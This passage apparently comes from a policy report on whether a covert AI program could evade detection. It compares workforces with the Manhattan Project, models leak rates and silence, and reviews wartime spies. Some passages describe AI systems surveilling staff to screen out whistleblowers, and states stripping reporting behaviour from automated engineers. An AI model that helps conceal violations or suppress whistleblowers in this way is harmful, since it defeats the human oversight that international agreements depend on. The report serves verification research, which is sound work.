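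This estimate is too high because all five companies also make products unrelated to AI, and too low because it leaves out server assembly and the thousands of firms that supply parts. It also rises with the number of chips ordered. A program that bought 500,000 chips would account for 64,000 to 85,000 people, more than all the plant operators of the Manhattan Project.

Construction workers are the hardest group to compare, because AI developers do not credit the crews who build their data centers. If a very large data center needs 5,000 construction workers at its peak, a program building two at the same time would have 10,000, about an eighth of the 84,500 on the Manhattan Project in June 1944. It would have to build 17 such sites at once to equal the wartime figure.

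| Kind of work | Manhattan Project, June 1944 | One AI program with 100,000 chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and research | A couple of thousand at Los Alamos | 168 to at least 1,700 | About 1–12 to 1 |
| Production | 40,500 | 13,000–17,000 (rough calculation) | About 2–3 to 1 |
| Construction | 84,500 | 10,000 (invented example) | About 8 to 1 |

A program with GPT-5's 470 contributors, 15,000 chip workers and 10,000 builders would depend on about 25,500 people. The Manhattan Project had five times as many at its peak. If the AI program used 500,000 chips, the ratio would drop below 2 to 1. Most of the original 270-to-1 gap therefore comes from which workers are counted as part of the program, and only a small part from AI needing less labor.

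The comparison above counts chip workers because they produce the one scarce input that AI designers cannot do without, as Oak Ridge workers did for the bomb's designers. One could argue that chip workers are suppliers and should be left out, since the wartime payroll omits suppliers such as the Congolese miners and the workers in ordinary factories who made the pumps and cables.

Frontier AI programs and the Manhattan Project are even closer in their number of informed insiders. The earlier estimate for the Manhattan Project was 1,000 to 5,000 people. That is 2 to 11 times the number for GPT-5, counting everyone on its list as an informed insider. The Gemini 2.5 list has at least 1,700 names, which is within the Manhattan Project's range, although many of those people probably know only their own part of the work.

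### Why buying chips keeps the payroll short

In 1942 nobody sold enriched uranium or plutonium, so the Army had to build the factories, hire people to run them and put those workers under its own security rules. An AI developer can buy its scarcest input, advanced chips, from a company that also sells them to other customers.

Several companies help make the chips that a developer orders. Nvidia designs the chip and pays TSMC to manufacture it. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run. TSMC relies on machines that only ASML makes, and two or three companies supply most of the memory. The price of each chip helps pay wages at all of these firms, but their employees are not on the developer's payroll.

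They also learn almost nothing about the developer. A technician in Taiwan who tests a batch of chips may not know which customer will receive them, and the customer may not yet know which model it will train on them. Chip workers make a standard product that doesn't reveal a program's purpose, so their managers, unlike those at Oak Ridge, don't have to hide it.

A developer that rents computing power needs fewer employees than one that buys its own hardware. If it trains its model in another company's data center, as OpenAI did with Microsoft's, it does not need its own technicians to replace broken chips or electricians to maintain the power supply. But it gives up some control, because the people who run the machines report to the other company.

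A state that could not buy chips would lose this advantage. To make its own, it would need tens of thousands of workers in a few enormous plants, much as the Manhattan Project did. Scher and colleagues think a chip supply chain would be hard to replicate in secret, though they note that China's emerging one already produces some notable AI chips. A covert AI program can stay small only if it gets its chips from the open market, from smugglers or from a stockpile.

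A covert program would need a larger staff than an open one that trained the same model, because concealment also takes people. A program could cheat on an agreement by tampering with its chips so that they gave inspectors false reports. But an expert in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people inside a manufacturing company would normally know of a change to a chip's design, because several layers of managers have to approve it and physical tests check for anomalies. An underwater data center would be hard to see from a satellite, but few companies have experience in building one. Burying a data center or disguising it as another kind of facility would probably cost more than building it openly and involve more accomplices.

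### What automation does to the count

AI systems now do some of the work for which people used to be listed as contributors. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes one example in unusual detail. Training a model to program better takes thousands of practice tasks, each with a working software environment and a reliable test of the answer. Making good tasks has traditionally taken a lot of manual work.

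At DeepSeek, AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) now build these tasks together. One agent checks whether a piece of software can run in an isolated environment, chooses a starting point and designs the task. Another installs the software, writes up the task and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more agents then try to solve it. An inspection agent checks their attempts for errors and loopholes, and if it finds any, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it back for another round.

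DeepSeek does not say how many jobs this saved, and it calls the model's ability to construct tasks far from perfect. The agents also depend on people, since many of the tasks start from programming sessions by employees and partners. Automation reduced the need for people to construct tasks, but DeepSeek brought in more human experts for the same model to help define what counts as good training data.

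Scher and colleagues point out that some major technology companies claim AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. Such claims are difficult to turn into staff numbers because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose a team of 500 spends 30 percent of its time writing code, and AI does 80 percent of that work. That would save 24 percent of the team's labor, so 380 people could do the same work. The saving would be smaller if they had to spend time checking the AI's code.

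The company might keep all 500 people and do about 30 percent more research, which is the likelier choice in a race with rivals. Companies also choose their own measures of automation, and they have commercial reasons to pick impressive ones. Although a high share of AI-written code strongly suggests that the work is changing, it is weak evidence that fewer people know the company's secrets.

How far AI researchers would let a program cut its human staff depends on whether labor or computing power limits research. If labor is the limit, AI researchers would let the program run many more experiments, and it would want to keep its human experts to direct them. If chips are the limit, extra researchers, human or AI, would mostly be waiting for computing time, and the program could cut staff without slowing down much. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how severe the shortage of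 computing power is.

Humans remain important to AI research for now, but he expects that to change substantially within the next several years. He thinks AI systems will probably do a large share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. A state could copy these systems at will and run the smaller ones on consumer hardware, so they would be considerably harder to find than human researchers. However, monitoring AI systems intensively would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way.

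Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even after full automation. The largest and least informed group would probably be the crews who build and maintain data centers. The leaders and the people who oversee the AI systems would know the most, and a covert program might need only a few dozen of them.

Automated engineers could also disclose violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report any they notice. A state that wanted to cheat could remove this training or leave it out, but whoever did so would know about the violation and could report it.

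## What mathematical models say about group size and secrecy

The best-known mathematical model of group size and secrecy comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), a study of conspiracy theories. Grimes calculated that if NASA had faked the moon landing and all 411,000 people it employed in 1965 had known, the chance of exposure would have reached 95 percent in about 3.7 years. The same formula applies to any group that keeps a secret, including a covert AI program.

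### The formula and where its leak rate comes from

The model gives each of N people the same chance p of revealing the secret in a year. One person stays silent for the year with probability 1 − p, so all N stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak that year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of exposures per year and applies the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare, independent events. The chance of exposure within t years is then

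L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst revealed unsound forensic work at the FBI in 1998. Grimes assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved the formula for p.

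| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He chose the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, to give the conspirators every advantage. That makes sense for showing that a huge conspiracy would fail, but a security officer who used the same rate would be optimistic about the staff.

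At exactly 4 in a million, the results over four years are as follows.

| People | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of exposure within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| 125,000 | 39% | 79% |

If each person has a 0.999996 chance of staying silent for a year, the chance that 125,000 people, roughly the Manhattan Project's peak, all do so is 0.999996^125,000, or about 0.607. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore about 0.393. The model multiplies this by four years to get 1.57, which gives a four-year leak risk of 1 − exp(−1.57), or 79 percent. For a group of 500, about the size of GPT-5's contributor list, the risk would take 25 years to reach 5 percent.

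These numbers do not support the paper's most quoted claim, that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". At the paper's rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach a 50% chance of exposure. The model predicts rapid failure only for groups of many thousands, or for people much more likely to talk than Grimes assumed.

### The correction

Three days after publication, a reader pointed out an error in the cases where the group shrinks over time (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Some of the paper's curves showed the total chance of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again.

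The science writer Robbins (2017) explained the error in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. If a group shrinks from 5,000 people to 2,500 over ten years, the faulty formula gives the same result as for a group that had 2,500 members throughout. At a rate of 5 in a million, the formula gives a 12 percent chance of exposure instead of about 16 percent.

Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year:

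L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds).

When N is constant, this reduces to the original formula, so the correction does not change the four-year figures above.

The model also overestimates how long very large groups can keep a secret. Its yearly term is a probability and can't exceed 1, so even a group of a billion people would take three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. Shorter time steps reduce this problem, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes 2021) uses weeks instead of years. In the first paper, exposure became 95 percent likely after 3.2 years for 714,000 drug company employees, compared with 45 weeks for a slightly larger group in the later one. Weekly steps raise the chance of exposure for 125,000 people over four years from 79 to 86 percent, but barely change the figures for 500 and 5,000 people.

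### How much leakier a small group would have to be

Suppose a program of 500 people is as likely to expose its secret as one of 125,000. The chance that everyone stays silent must then be the same in both, so

(1 − p₅₀₀)^500 = (1 − p)^125,000.

Taking the 500th root of both sides gives 1 − p₅₀₀ = (1 − p)^250. For small rates, p₅₀₀ is about 250 times p, so each member of the small group would have to be about 250 times as likely to talk as each member of the large group. If the large group's rate is 4 in a million per year, the small group's would have to be about 1 in 1,000.

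That requirement is hard to meet, because even the FBI rate, the highest in Grimes's table, is only about 60 times the lowest. At the FBI rate, a group of 500 people would have a 37 percent chance of exposure over four years, less than half the chance for the large group.

But most of the 125,000 did not know what they were working on, and the earlier estimate was that only 1,000 to 5,000 did. If all 500 people in the AI program know its purpose, the break-even factor falls from 250 to between 2 and 10. At a leak probability of 4 in a million per person per year, the chance of exposure over four years is 0.8 percent for the AI program and between 1.6 and 7.6 percent for the Manhattan Project. The gap between the programs shrinks from 78 percentage points to at most 7.

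But the leak rate has to change along with the headcount. Grimes calculated his rate using the NSA's entire staff, although he expected that far fewer people knew about PRISM. Robbins thinks the real number could have been in the hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, PRISM's exposure after six years implies a rate of about 4 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than Grimes's estimate.

| Informed insiders | Four-year exposure at 4 in a million | Four-year exposure at 4 in 10,000 |
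|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 73% |
| 5,000 | 7.6% | 97% |

A covert program of 500 people could therefore be nearly safe or have about an even chance of exposure, depending on how many NSA employees knew about one program, which nobody outside the agency can say. The break-even factor is more reliable because it depends only on the ratio of the two groups' sizes. An AI insider could plausibly be two or three times as likely to talk as a physicist at Los Alamos, but it is hard to imagine one being 250 times as likely to talk as a wartime worker.

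### What the critics say

The philosopher Hagen objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that all three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that never did, and leaving them out can make the estimated leak rate much too high. If ten offices of 500 people each had a secret to keep for six years and one office leaked, counting all ten would give one leak in 30,000 person-years, or about 33 per million person-years. A researcher who heard only about the office that leaked would count one leak in 3,000 person-years, a rate ten times too high.

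Grimes conceded that his sample might bias the rate upward, but he thought the true rate was still probably higher than his estimate, because he had deliberately overstated the number of people involved and because even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. The sample bias and the overstated headcount push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

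The sample is also tiny and unrepresentative. All three cases are American, and Robbins notes that two come from security or law enforcement agencies, where keeping secrets is part of the job and the consequences of talking are extreme. None involves a group of ten or twenty people. In nmrqip's discussion thread on the paper, the economist Richard Tol said that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, replied that three estimates were better than none, and that applying a classic formula to a new subject was a real contribution. Both are right, but Bauch's defense gives a government little help in deciding how far to rely on leaks.

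The people who exposed the three secrets may not have helped keep them. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, argues that they discovered what others were doing and objected, so the cases do not measure how often conspirators betray one another. Hagen accepts part of this but points out that all three worked inside the institutions concerned. For an AI program, the people who might leak therefore include a cloud engineer or an accountant who discovers the secret, as well as everyone the managers briefed.

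Hagen also disputes the length Grimes used for the Tuskegee study. The study ran for 40 years, but Grimes counted only from 1947, on the grounds that it became unethical when doctors had penicillin and withheld it. Hagen considers it unethical from the start, and says the model should in any case use how long the secret lasted. Using 40 years lowers that case's rate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

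He goes too far, though, when he treats the study as proof that the model is invalid. If each person had a 4-in-a-million chance of leaking each year, a secret shared by 6,700 people would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years. One such case is therefore not surprising, although it does count against the claim that large conspiracies fail quickly.

### Unequal people and shared grievances

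Real insiders have different leak rates, but a group with unequal rates behaves almost exactly like one in which everyone has the average rate. These differences become important if managers can tell who the risky people are. Suppose 490 people each have a rate of 1 in a million and ten others each have a rate of 1 in 1,000. Keeping those ten out would cut the program's risk by about 95 percent.

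Small programs can be choosier about whom they hire, but a program that needs a skill few people have may have to hire a risky person anyway.

Insiders also influence one another. If a program does something its staff find outrageous, many may want to talk at once, and if morale is good, perhaps nobody will. If programs average two leaks each over some period and the leaks are independent, 86 percent of programs will leak at least once. If instead half the programs have unhappy staff and average four leaks, while the other half have none, only 49 percent will leak. So for the same average number of leaks, shared loyalties and grievances leave more programs with no leaks at all. They also make past silence a poor guide to the future, because a program that hasn't leaked for years may leak several times in the month after a scandal.

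### Leaks that nobody acts on

Grimes's model counts every leak as an exposure, which Hagen shows was false even for the cases Grimes used. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but little happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information with limited effect, whereas Snowden succeeded because he brought proof.

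Buxtun, too, had tried repeatedly before he succeeded. Another group of professionals, including Public Health Service employee Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial condemning the Tuskegee study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it. Because such attempts can fail, people talk more often than secrets come out. If only one disclosure in five convinces anyone, a talking rate of 20 in a million produces an exposure rate of 4 in a million.

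An employee of an AI company might also be disbelieved. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal online post, considers a company that secretly uses AI to speed up its own AI research enormously. If an employee announced this, people might dismiss it as hype because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. One commenter adds that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal correspondence or logs of what the model had done. The comments also suggest that a company could spread fake leaks until nobody took a real one seriously.

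Disbelief does much less to protect a program's contents. A spy who hands over working designs has to convince only one foreign service, whose experts can test them. Counting only Klaus Fuchs among the couple of thousand people at Los Alamos over two or three years gives a rate of loss dozens of times higher than Grimes's rate of exposure.

### Does compartmentalization rescue large conspiracies?

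Hagen thinks a few hundred people, about a thousandth of Grimes's figure, might have been enough to fake the moon landing. Grimes replied to this kind of objection in his 2021 paper, arguing that compartmentalization fails in a scientific conspiracy because science depends on outside checking. Researchers who had no part in faking a result would test it, find the fraud and then have to join the cover-up.

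This reply is fair when the results are public. Anyone with a laboratory could examine the published coronavirus genome, for example. A covert AI program publishes nothing for outside researchers to check, and its managers can keep staff in separate teams, as the Army did at Oak Ridge. The reply therefore supports Grimes's conclusions about vaccines and climate science, but it does not apply to secret state programs. For those, the right number to use is the number of informed insiders.

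AI workers could reduce that number further. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a scenario in which a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers, while other AI systems monitor the staff's computers and profile employees to keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects. The company could reassign the other researchers to ordinary projects to avoid a sudden wave of departures that might reveal the secret work. With 20 informed insiders and a rate of 4 in 10,000, the chance of exposure over four years is about 3 percent. To match the 52 percent for a team of 500, each of the 20 would have to be 25 times as likely to talk.

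### One insider's choice

Grimes's model takes the leak rate as given, but a simple economic model helps explain what might raise or lower it. An efficiency wage, which is pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere, gives the worker something to lose if they are fired for breaking the rules. In the economics of deterrence, the expected penalty for an offense is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

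Consider an insider who objects to what the program is doing and can stay silent, leave quietly or disclose. Let V be the pay still to come, over and above what the insider could earn elsewhere, and F the legal and personal punishment for disclosure. The chance of getting caught is q. Disclosing is worth B to the insider, in conscience, revenge or reward money, and leaving is worth R, the relief of no longer taking part. Compared with staying silent, the choices are then worth:

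- Leave quietly: R − V
- Disclose: B − q(V + F)

Pay still to be earned, such as shares that an employee receives only after several more years in the job, discourages both, because an insider who leaves or gets caught loses it. Money already in the bank is not part of V, since the insider keeps it after leaving. Savings also make further pay less important, and someone who no longer needs a salary gives up less by resigning on principle. But if the state can confiscate savings, they become part of F.

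An offer from abroad lowers V, so the insider has less to lose by disclosing, and it also makes leaving attractive. The table gives an invented example in millions of dollars, with B = 1.2, R = 1.0 and q = 0.5.

| Situation | V | F | Leave | Disclose | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most pay still to come | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.3 | Stay silent |
| Most pay already banked | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.45 | Leave, narrowly |
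| Offer abroad, prosecution still possible | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.6 | Leave |
| Offer abroad, mostly out of prosecutors' reach | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 | Disclose |

In the third case, the insider takes the job abroad instead of leaking. In the fourth, the job also protects the insider from punishment, so disclosure becomes the better choice. Whether mobility makes leaks more likely therefore depends heavily on whether a country can still punish people who have moved abroad.

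An employee could leave first and talk later, when there is no pay left to lose. The example assumes that leaving satisfies most of the insider's conscience. Of the 1.2 million that disclosure was worth to the insider, 1.0 million came from the wish to stop taking part. The remaining 0.2 million is less than the expected punishment of 0.5 million, so the insider stays silent after leaving. If leaving does nothing for the insider's conscience, someone who accepts a job offer becomes a former employee with a strong motive to talk and little to lose. An employer can reduce this risk by making some pay depend on silence after departure.

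When an employee leaves quietly, the program stays hidden, but their knowledge goes with them to the new employer, which matters a great deal if that employer is in a rival state. A covert program might therefore forbid people to leave. That would keep their knowledge inside, but the insiders who most wanted to leave would then have to choose between staying silent and disclosing the program.

Group size also affects q, because a small staff is easier to watch, and a higher q may reduce the leak rate in a small program. This would counter the intuition that each member of a small group is a bigger risk. Nobody has fitted the model to data on AI staff, so it can't be used to tell which effect is larger. The model also works badly for people who act from conviction, as most of the atomic spies did, because pay and punishment have less influence on someone whose B is very large.

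### What silence tells an observer

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a covert AI program. Years pass and it hears nothing. How far it should lower its estimate depends on d, the chance that news of a real program would have reached it by now. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(program | silence) = 0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8).

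If a real program would have had a 50 percent chance of leaking, d is 0.5 and the government's estimate falls from 20 percent to 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percent. If the chance was only 5 percent, the estimate falls to 0.19/0.99, or about 19 percent, so the government has learned almost nothing from the years of silence. To bring the estimate down to 1 percent, the government would need to be about 96 percent sure that it would have heard about a real program.

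Silence is much stronger evidence against a large hidden program than a small one. At a leak rate of 4 in a million, four years of silence would lower the estimated chance that a hidden program exists from 20 to 5 percent if 125,000 people all knew its purpose, but only to 19.9 percent if 500 did. If those 500 people were a hundred times as likely to talk, the estimate would fall to about 11 percent. A government can't infer much from silence until it has some idea how many people a hidden program would need and how likely they are to talk.

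The government also has to hear the leak and believe it. If a real program would produce a leaker half the time, but the government would dismiss half of those leakers as cranks, d is only 0.25 and silence lowers the estimate to 16 percent. A leak to a third country's intelligence service might never reach the government.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews can add confidence that no secret AI development is under way, and rates this approach as highly feasible within a year. The calculation suggests that it would add little confidence if governments only waited for someone to talk. Governments can raise d by making it easier and safer to come forward. Scher proposes secure whistleblower channels, including anonymous ones, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit researchers for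 an illegal project. Anonymous channels lower an insider's chance of getting caught, and stings make organizers wary of approaching new people. But if a program responds by recruiting fewer people, fewer can use the channels, so d might rise less than the designers of these measures hope.

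## Who leaked from the historical programs, and how

Army counterintelligence agents investigated more than 1,500 cases in which secret information about the Manhattan Project reached unauthorized people. This figure is from the security volume of the Manhattan District's internal history, which the US government finished declassifying only in 2014. According to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the agents also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage, about 200 of suspected sabotage and over 1,000 general investigations of subversion.

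### What the investigators counted and what they missed

Most of the 1,500 cases seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Employees who talked too freely usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

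The count starts in September 1943, but sources disagree about when the Army finished the history. *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (a New York Times report reposted by Batvinis, 2014) dates it to December 1945, while *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) dates it to 1944. If the later date is right and the project employed 100,000 people on average, there was about one case a year for every 150 people. That is more than 1,600 times the rate of 4 in a million in Grimes's model. But Grimes counted only disclosures that made a secret public, and very few of the Army's cases can have given the listener useful information.

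The Manhattan Project's security agents were thorough. One worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, and others posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers. Soviet agents and sympathizers still penetrated the project. Aftergood points out that the Army's history is therefore wrong to claim that the security agents' quick action stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out.

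Investigators found some of the espionage. In 1944, the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, an officer of the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Adams later slipped out of the country. But at least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and investigators caught none of them while they worked there.

Part of the reason is that the Army's security system concentrated mainly on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty, as General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told a congressional hearing after the war. Groves had worried that Congress would find out how much the project cost and cut off the money. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a report posted on an online forum, adds that the FBI and Army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies and were hostile to each other.

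### Five spies

Klaus Fuchs had by far the best access of the known spies. He was a German physicist and Communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain, and he offered to help Soviet intelligence while working on British bomb research. As a member of the scientific staff at Los Alamos, he could attend technical meetings across the laboratory's divisions. He had also worked on the control system for the gaseous diffusion plant. In *Oscar Seborer*, Carr (2020), a historian at the laboratory, considers Fuchs almost unique among senior researchers in knowing both bomb design and the production of bomb material in detail.

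Fuchs passed his information to a courier, Harry Gold. Fuchs's sister sometimes helped the two men make contact. In 1949 American codebreakers in the Venona project identified Fuchs from wartime Soviet cables. The British did not want to reveal this source, so they needed a confession. Their interrogator let Fuchs believe that he might keep his job if he talked, and Fuchs eventually confessed. He spent about nine years in prison.

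In 1944 Theodore Hall, the project's youngest physicist at 19, approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. He said only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon, and that it should follow the work closely so nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Hall and Fuchs both supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured the Soviets that it was not an FBI trick. Venona exposed Hall too, but he did not confess. The US government would not reveal the decoded cables in court, so it did not prosecute him.

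David Greenglass, a soldier and machinist, made parts for the explosive charges that squeezed the plutonium. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him. Greenglass gave the Soviets information and a piece of the triggering mechanism. Gold collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip to New Mexico in June 1945, and after his arrest in 1950 he led the FBI to Greenglass. Hall had a different courier, so Gold's arrest did not endanger him.

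Oscar Seborer came from a family of New York Communists. The Army sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos, where his group worked on the circuit that set off all the bomb's detonators at once. Klehr and Haynes (2019) report in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that he passed information through Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company Amtorg. Navy officials labeled Seborer a security risk in 1949 because of his Communist connections, but they found no sign of spying. In 1951 he sailed to Europe with his brother Stuart and Stuart's wife and mother-in-law, and they ended up in the Soviet bloc.

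The FBI learned what Seborer had done only because Needleman confided in Jack Childs, a fellow Communist who was an FBI informant. Agents then had to limit their questions, since a full investigation might have exposed Childs. The public learned Seborer's name in 2019, four years after he died in Moscow.

Nobody knows exactly what Seborer gave away. Needleman said it was "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but a 1947 KGB message says that his group had hardly been used. The New York Times suggested in 2020 that he probably knew more than the other Los Alamos spies. Carr finds no evidence for this and thinks Seborer's information was worth about as much as Greenglass's. His argument is convincing because Seborer's job gave him access to a few electronic components, while Fuchs understood how the whole bomb worked.

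George Koval was a trained GRU agent before he joined the project. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932 and returned secretly in 1940. The US Army drafted him under his own name, sent him to study electrical engineering and then assigned him to Oak Ridge. He monitored radiation there, which allowed him to go almost anywhere. In June 1945 he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made the bomb's initiator, the part that helps start the chain reaction. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the GRU received his report on the production of polonium, the initiator's key ingredient, in February 1946.

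George Koval sailed for France in 1948 and never came back, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*. The FBI began investigating him in the mid-1950s. When President Putin honored him posthumously in 2007, the Russian defense ministry's newspaper claimed that the first Soviet bomb had used an initiator made to his recipe. The claim warrants some caution because it came from the state that was honoring him. Koval wrote that he received no high awards on his return and had trouble finding work.

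| Spy | Post | Investigators identified him | Public learned his name | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist | 1949 | 1950 | About nine years in prison |
| Hall | Junior physicist | About 1950 | 1995 | None |
| Greenglass | Machinist | 1950 | 1950 | Nearly ten years in prison |
| Seborer | Electrical technician | 1955 | 2019 | None |
| Koval | Radiation monitor | Mid-1950s | 2007 | None |

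All five believed in communism, and money seems to have mattered little. Fuchs later accepted some, but told his Soviet contact that he did so to prove his loyalty. The KGB paid even volunteers because a spy who had taken money found it harder to stop or confess. Fuchs's sister, Greenglass's brother-in-law and Seborer's brothers all had some part in the spying, which gave the three men another reason to continue.

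Greenglass, Seborer and Koval all came through the Special Engineer Detachment, which the Army set up to supply the project with technically trained soldiers. The Army needed them quickly and could not be very selective. A smaller program might have had time to discover Seborer's family connections or Koval's years in the Soviet Union. Fuchs would have been much harder to turn away, because few people could do his job.

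### A leak rate for Los Alamos

The four known Los Alamos spies provide a rough leak rate. Suppose the laboratory had an average of 1,500 to 3,000 people, including soldiers, for the two and a half years from its opening in 1943 to the end of the war. That makes 3,750 to 7,500 staff-years. Counting each spy once, the rate per person per year is between

4 / 7,500 ≈ 5 in 10,000 and 4 / 3,750 ≈ 11 in 10,000.

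This is about 130 to 270 times Grimes's rate of 4 in a million. But it is based on only four cases, and chance could easily have made that two or seven. A standard 95 percent interval widens the range to between 1.5 and 27 in 10,000. Even the lowest figure is more than 35 times Grimes's rate. The staff also included clerks and others who knew little, so the rate among informed insiders was probably higher.

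The two rates measure different kinds of failure. Grimes estimated a rate of exposure, while the Los Alamos spies caused a loss of contents.

In a program of 500 people with Los Alamos's rate of spying, the chance of at least one spy over four years would be 66 to 88 percent. This is a warning about small programs rather than a forecast, because the Soviet Union of the 1940s had admirers among scientists all over the world, and few governments today could count on so many volunteers. Los Alamos also has the selection problem that Hagen found in Grimes's examples, since people study it because it had spies.

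Los Alamos had under 2 percent of the Manhattan Project's workforce but four of its five best-known spies. Even if the project had 20 spies, that would be one in 25,000 of the half million people who worked on it. A bomb project that bought its uranium and plutonium would have needed far fewer workers, but it would still have needed scientists in the jobs Fuchs and Hall held. An AI program that buys its chips likewise needs fewer workers but still needs its researchers.

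The production workforce included spies too. Russell McNutt, an engineer, supplied designs for the Oak Ridge plant, and Koval worked at Oak Ridge. Altogether, Soviet agents passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help, so espionage may have saved it two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything so carefully, but he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty.

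### How the Army kept everyone else quiet

Compartmentalization worked best on people who did not need to understand the bomb. At Los Alamos, employees outside the scientific staff received only the information their tasks required. Seborer's job gave him access to the firing circuit, but Carr thinks it would have been very hard for him to get important documents from other groups, and probably impossible to get design records from other divisions. The rules were looser in practice, and a safe could stay open during the day if someone with the right access was watching it.

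The scientific staff, including Fuchs, had broader access because physicists had to know about their colleagues' problems to help solve them. Tighter rules would have reduced what Fuchs could steal, but they would also have slowed everyone else in a race against Germany.

Isolation made contact with outsiders difficult but did not prevent it. Los Alamos was on a remote plateau, censors read the mail, and residents used a post office box in Santa Fe as their address. But residents could still go into town and take leave. Fuchs met Gold in Santa Fe, Greenglass met Gold in Albuquerque, and Hall made his first contact with the Soviets during a visit to New York. A spy needs only a few such meetings, so security officers have to prevent all of them.

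The government also asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic research, and nearly all of them complied. This helped contain careless talk, because rumors spread less when nobody publishes them, but it did nothing to stop couriers from carrying documents.

According to the Army's own history, people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting. The Army did not rely mainly on the threat of prison. Patriotism and loyalty seem a plausible explanation for most of the workforce, but the spies could see themselves as loyal to the Allied cause too, since the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany. The alliance may also have made investigators less suspicious, because they were looking mainly for German agents.

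On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. It did so partly because journalists and tens of thousands of former employees were likely to start talking, and a single authorized account would show them what they could and couldn't discuss. Soviet engineers then used the report as a general guide and filled some of its gaps with information from spies.

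### How the Soviet biological program stayed hidden

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program with methods that a democracy could hardly have used in peacetime. One of its early laboratories, founded in 1933, occupied a former monastery in Suzdal. According to Zilinskas's 2016 history, the staff lived in the monks' cells and needed special permission to leave. Later the state built closed cities for its nuclear weapons work, left them off public maps and gave them postal-code names such as Chelyabinsk-40. Residents got better housing and food than most Soviet citizens, and in return they accepted guarded gates and limits on visitors.

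The Soviet Union controlled foreign travel even more tightly. Citizens needed an exit visa to go abroad, and the authorities could refuse one for years to anyone who knew state secrets. Insiders who wanted to leak to a foreign government therefore had few ways to reach one.

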